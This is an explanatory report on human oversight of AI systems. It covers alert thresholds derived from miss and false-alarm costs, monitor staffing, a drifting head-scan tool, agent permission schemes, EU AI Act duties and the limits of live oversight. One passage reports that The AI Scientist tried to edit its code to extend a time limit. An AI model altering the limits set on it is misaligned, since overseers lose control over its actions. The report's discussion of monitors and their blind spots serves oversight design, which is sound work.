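- **AI system.** Overseers can see scores, the share of scans flagged and the processing time almost at once. These are only indirect evidence that a patient is at risk.
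- **Human user.** Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, sometimes override the software. A fall in overrides could mean that the software has improved or that the radiologists have stopped checking it.
- **Organisation.** Staff shortages, software updates and outsourcing can all explain a change in the other signals. For example, a hospital might send its night-time scans to a firm that uses a different AI tool.

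An overseer who watches only one part of the system can misread what they see. If a network fault stops some scans from reaching the software, the number of flags will fall, just as it would if fewer patients had bleeds. Comparing the number of scans sent with the number analysed would distinguish the two causes.

### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

How strong the evidence should be before an overseer intervenes depends on the losses from false alarms and misses. Let p be the probability that a case is faulty, C_FA the loss from a false alarm, and C_M the extra loss from leaving a faulty case alone (a miss).

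- Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA.
- Not intervening has an expected cost of p × C_M.

Intervening is cheaper when p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent; if it costs 2,000 times as much, the threshold is 1/2,001, or 0.05 per cent. In the supplier payments example, a false alarm costs €50 and a miss costs €950, so the same rule gives a threshold of 5 per cent.

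A lower threshold produces more flags to read. The table applies the rule to the earlier chatbot monitor, again with a d′ of 3.6 and three minutes per flag.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Flags a day | Reading time a day | Faults missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 24 | 1 hour | 31 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 139 | 7 hours | 15 |
| 2,000 times | 0.05% | 3,640 | 182 hours | 2 |

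If one overseer can handle 80 flags a day, the company needs two overseers for the second row and 46 for the third. If it can't hire 46, it must accept more misses or improve the monitor. With a d′ of 4.6, the monitor would raise only about 1,120 flags a day in the third row.

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, and someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. That judgement is partly moral, especially when a miss could kill someone, but it often doesn't need to be exact. If a case has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, intervening is right whenever a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

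Each possible action has its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm with some actions than with others. A second look at a scan takes a radiologist a few minutes, but suspending the software deprives every patient of faster triage, so suspension requires stronger evidence.

### Approval beforehand, live watching or later review

The threshold takes account of how likely and how severe a harm is. The speed and reversibility of the harm determine when a person has to look. Live watching can prevent a harm only if:

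time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

An AI agent can delete the only copy of a file in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person watching live to stop it. The organisation could require a person's approval before each deletion. It could also have the software keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days. Deletion would then be reversible, so a weekly review might be enough.

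Automated insulin delivery, another case from Gaube and colleagues, combines all three arrangements. A sensor measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, and a pump automatically adjusts the background insulin supply, even while the person sleeps.

- The person initiates the larger doses at meals. Nobody can take insulin back out of the body, although sugar can counteract it.
- Dangerous glucose levels usually develop slowly enough for a warning to help, so the device watches them live. It alerts the person with vibrations and sounds that get louder.
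- Slightly wrong settings do their harm over months. Clinicians look for these in a routine review every quarter.

People can also set limits before an AI agent starts, such as which files it may open or how long it may run. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this steering. They describe 2024 tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When some experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Such limits need to be enforced by software the agent can't change.

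### Four overseers of one medical tool

In the hospital case, the software checks each head scan as it arrives and moves scans with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' list. The signals, roles and powers below largely follow Gaube and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

Suppose a group of hospitals makes 1,000 head scans a month, and 100 of them show a bleed. The software flags 90 of these and 45 of the other 900. That leaves 865 unflagged scans, of which ten, or 1.2 per cent, show a bleed. Under the threshold rule, radiologists should read the unflagged scans too if a missed bleed does more than about 85 times as much harm as an unnecessary reading. It almost certainly does, because a bleed can kill within hours. Radiologists should therefore read every scan and use the flags to decide the order.

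| Role | Signal | Form | Frequency | Threshold | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Flag, or no flag, on one scan | Category, with the suspected area marked on the image | Every scan | 0.05% chance of a bleed, if a miss is 2,000 times as costly | Read the scan, override the software, alert the surgeons |
| Clinical safety officer | Bleeds that the software missed, by scanner | Trend with control limits | Monthly, and after an incident or update | Seven misses in a month on one scanner | Suspend the software for that scanner |
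| Developer | Hit rate by scanner model and software version | Comparison, with links to the scans | Weekly, and after a hospital's report | Hit rate clearly below 90% | Recalibrate, retrain or correct the software |
| Compliance officer | Incident reports, audit findings, uses outside the approval | Report with the evidence attached | Scheduled audits, and after a serious incident | Any breach of the approval, or serious harm that the software may have caused | Demand a correction, notify the regulator, have the software withdrawn |

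The radiologist handles real-time oversight, the safety officer and developer handle systemic oversight, and the compliance officer handles compliance oversight. The compliance officer's threshold is a legal test, and a duty to report a serious incident can apply even if the fault never happens again.

### How one drifting error reaches all four

Now suppose one hospital installs a new scanner, which handles 300 of the 1,000 scans a month, including 30 with bleeds. Its images are smoother than the old scanner's, and the software's hit rate on them falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

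**The radiologist** opens an unflagged scan that has waited two hours, finds a thin bleed, alerts the surgeons and reports the miss. This gets the patient help but doesn't reveal the drift. Misses across all the hospitals rise from 10 to 14.5 a month, but if 20 radiologists share the work, each sees about 0.7 a month instead of 0.5, a change nobody would notice.

**The safety officer** sees the misses grouped by scanner. The new scanner averages 7.5 misses a month instead of 3. An alarm threshold of seven misses a month gives a false alarm on this scanner about once in three years and has a 65 per cent chance of detecting the fault in any one month. A single chart for all scanners, with a similar false-alarm rate, would have only about a 28 per cent chance.

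These figures assume that radiologists report every miss. If they report only half, the officer's chance of detecting the fault in a given month falls from 65 to 7 per cent. The hospital could instead have software look for misses by comparing each radiologist's final report with the AI's output, but this would not detect any bleed that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

Once the alarm goes off, the officer suspends the software for the new scanner and tells the radiologists why. They need to know because the chance of a bleed in an unflagged scan from this scanner has risen from 1.2 to 2.8 per cent.

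**The developer** needs about 33 scans with bleeds to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 75 per cent from one of 90 per cent. One hospital takes more than a month to produce that many, but ten hospitals using the same scanner at the same rate could produce them within four days. The developer might therefore detect the fault before any hospital does, but only if the hospitals share their final diagnoses as well as their scans. The developer then traces the misses to the smoother images and retrains the model.

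The compliance officer checks whether the approval covered the new scanner and whether the two-hour delay harmed the patient seriously enough to require a report. The officer might then demand that hospitals test the software on known bleeds before they start using any new scanner.

The error reached the later roles only because someone passed it on. Gaube and colleagues list delayed escalation and unclear responsibility among the risks of oversight in this case. A written rule can reduce them by naming the recipient, the evidence to attach, the deadline and what happens if nobody answers. For example, each report of a missed bleed could automatically include the scan and identify the scanner and software version. If the safety officer didn't acknowledge the report within one working day, it would go to the head of radiology. Meanwhile, the radiologist must keep the power to disregard the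 software.

### Levels of alert in aircraft and in agent software

An organisation can set several alert thresholds, each with a different response. US rules for large aircraft define three levels of alert. A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, so pilots can see how urgent a problem is before they know what it is.

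Proposed schemes for AI agents tend to define levels by what the agent may do. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, proposes that software decide on every consequential action before the agent takes it. The software permits the action, sends it to a person for review or denies it, and records the reason.

Agent software has an advantage over an aircraft because its actions can often wait for an answer, while a plane keeps flying. But the three levels don't specify how long a reviewer may take or what happens if nobody responds, so a scheme for agents needs deadlines as well as permissions. Denying the action if nobody has responded after ten minutes would suit a payment to an unknown account, but it could be the wrong default if the agent is trying to shut down an overheating machine.

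Sirkkavaara also wants each risk score to come with a range. He contrasts a risk of 0.4 that probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45 with one that could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. If 0.4 is the best estimate in both cases, the threshold rule leads to the same immediate action, but the range matters for deciding whether to investigate further. With a threshold of 0.5, more evidence could easily change the decision in the second case but probably not in the first.

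In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects to this approach, arguing that people should examine an agent's permissions before its actions. If an agent can read, export and delete data, he says, someone should have to justify giving it all three powers. Wehrung also fears a system of constant prior authorisation, which would make agents useless. Sirkkavaara replies that most actions would pass without human review, and that records of what an agent did are needed to check whether its permissions were justified. Sirkkavaara offers no test results for the scheme and is promoting his own software that implements it.

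### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act divide the legal work between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it.

- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.
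- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign competent overseers and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
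- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, Article 72 also requires them to analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Article 14's proportionality requirement supports giving different signals to different overseers, but none of these articles sets an alarm threshold or prescribes a display. Sirkkavaara interprets Article 14 as requiring a separate decision for each action an agent takes.

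Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, which would include the hiring system.
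- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review includes medical devices in this group, so this date would normally apply to the head-scan software.

Monitoring by providers may be an exception. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, Article 72 and the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 have applied to AI in such products since 2 August 2026. If so, the developer of the head-scan software must already monitor it, two years before the hospital's duties under Article 26 begin. Developers should check this against the amended law, because the other summaries give only the later dates for high-risk duties.

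The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans instead of a binding template, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the template by 2 February 2026. For AI in products, the Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so a hospital's duties could come to depend partly on medical device law.

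### Whether people can oversee fast systems live

Article 14 depends on people being able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 human oversight policies and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight such policies require. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

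The speed of AI agents and the length of their records make the problem worse. Gaube and colleagues, who generally favour human oversight, accept that live oversight of multi-agent systems may be infeasible, citing Samir Passi's *Agentic AI Has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025). They suggest that such systems may also need limits built in before deployment.

Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read them all. If the agents finished in five minutes, an overseer reading at that speed would have read less than a fifth of the text by then.

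Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that reading speed isn't the only obstacle. The laboratory tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the test. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

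Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible.

The fieldwork also suggests what a helpful signal might look like. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checked the leg data with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong early in the analysis, and he can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log. The graph would probably not reveal a shift of one frame, however. Passi and Singh recommend cues like this, which show a person what they need to act on, rather than displays of everything the agent does. An expert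 on a high-stakes task may still need the detailed record, while a novice may do better with automatic alerts and simple summaries.

This evidence is stronger for reviewing agents afterwards than for watching them live. The team examined its agents' outputs and logs after each run instead of watching them continuously. Passi and Singh infer that live monitoring must be harder, since overseers would face the same excess of information with less time. The inference is plausible, but the published cases come from one laboratory and don't compare live monitoring with later review.

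Live oversight seems to work in air traffic control. In a case described by Gaube and colleagues, controllers continuously check an AI system's conflict alerts and predicted flight paths against other information. They can change or reject a recommendation, ask a pilot, or turn off some of the AI's functions and work manually. Gaube and colleagues report that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in this field, and that many organisations have a basic backup system for landing aircraft safely. But controllers are highly trained, and each watches a limited area. They also have independent information to check the AI's output against, which an overseer of software agents often lacks.

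Sirkkavaara's defence relies on people reviewing only selected cases. He notes that banks score every transaction by computer and send only a small fraction to people. Suppose 1,200 agents each take an action every ten seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one. Reviewing all 7,200 actions a minute would take 3,600 people working without a break. If a monitor sends only one action in 1,000 for review, about four people are enough.

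Those four people would never see a harmful action that the monitor let through, so they oversee the monitor's selections more than they oversee the agents. They would also need to recognise any harmful actions they did receive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly failed to do this, even though each command waited for their approval.

The sceptics therefore seem right that a person can't follow everything a fast group of agents does, but people can still do useful work while the agents run. They can approve a few irreversible actions, provided the software holds each one until they answer. They can also decide whether to restart agents that a monitor has paused, because the pause means they don't have to keep up with the agents. Both methods depend on the monitor or the rules selecting the right actions, and neither is useful if people approve whatever they see.

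Passi and Singh also want to keep oversight, but they object to making the individual user responsible for it without the means to carry it out, since the user may then take the blame for failures that began with the developer or the employer. They want the organisations that deploy agents to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records or require it to repeat a task, and to give those people time and training.
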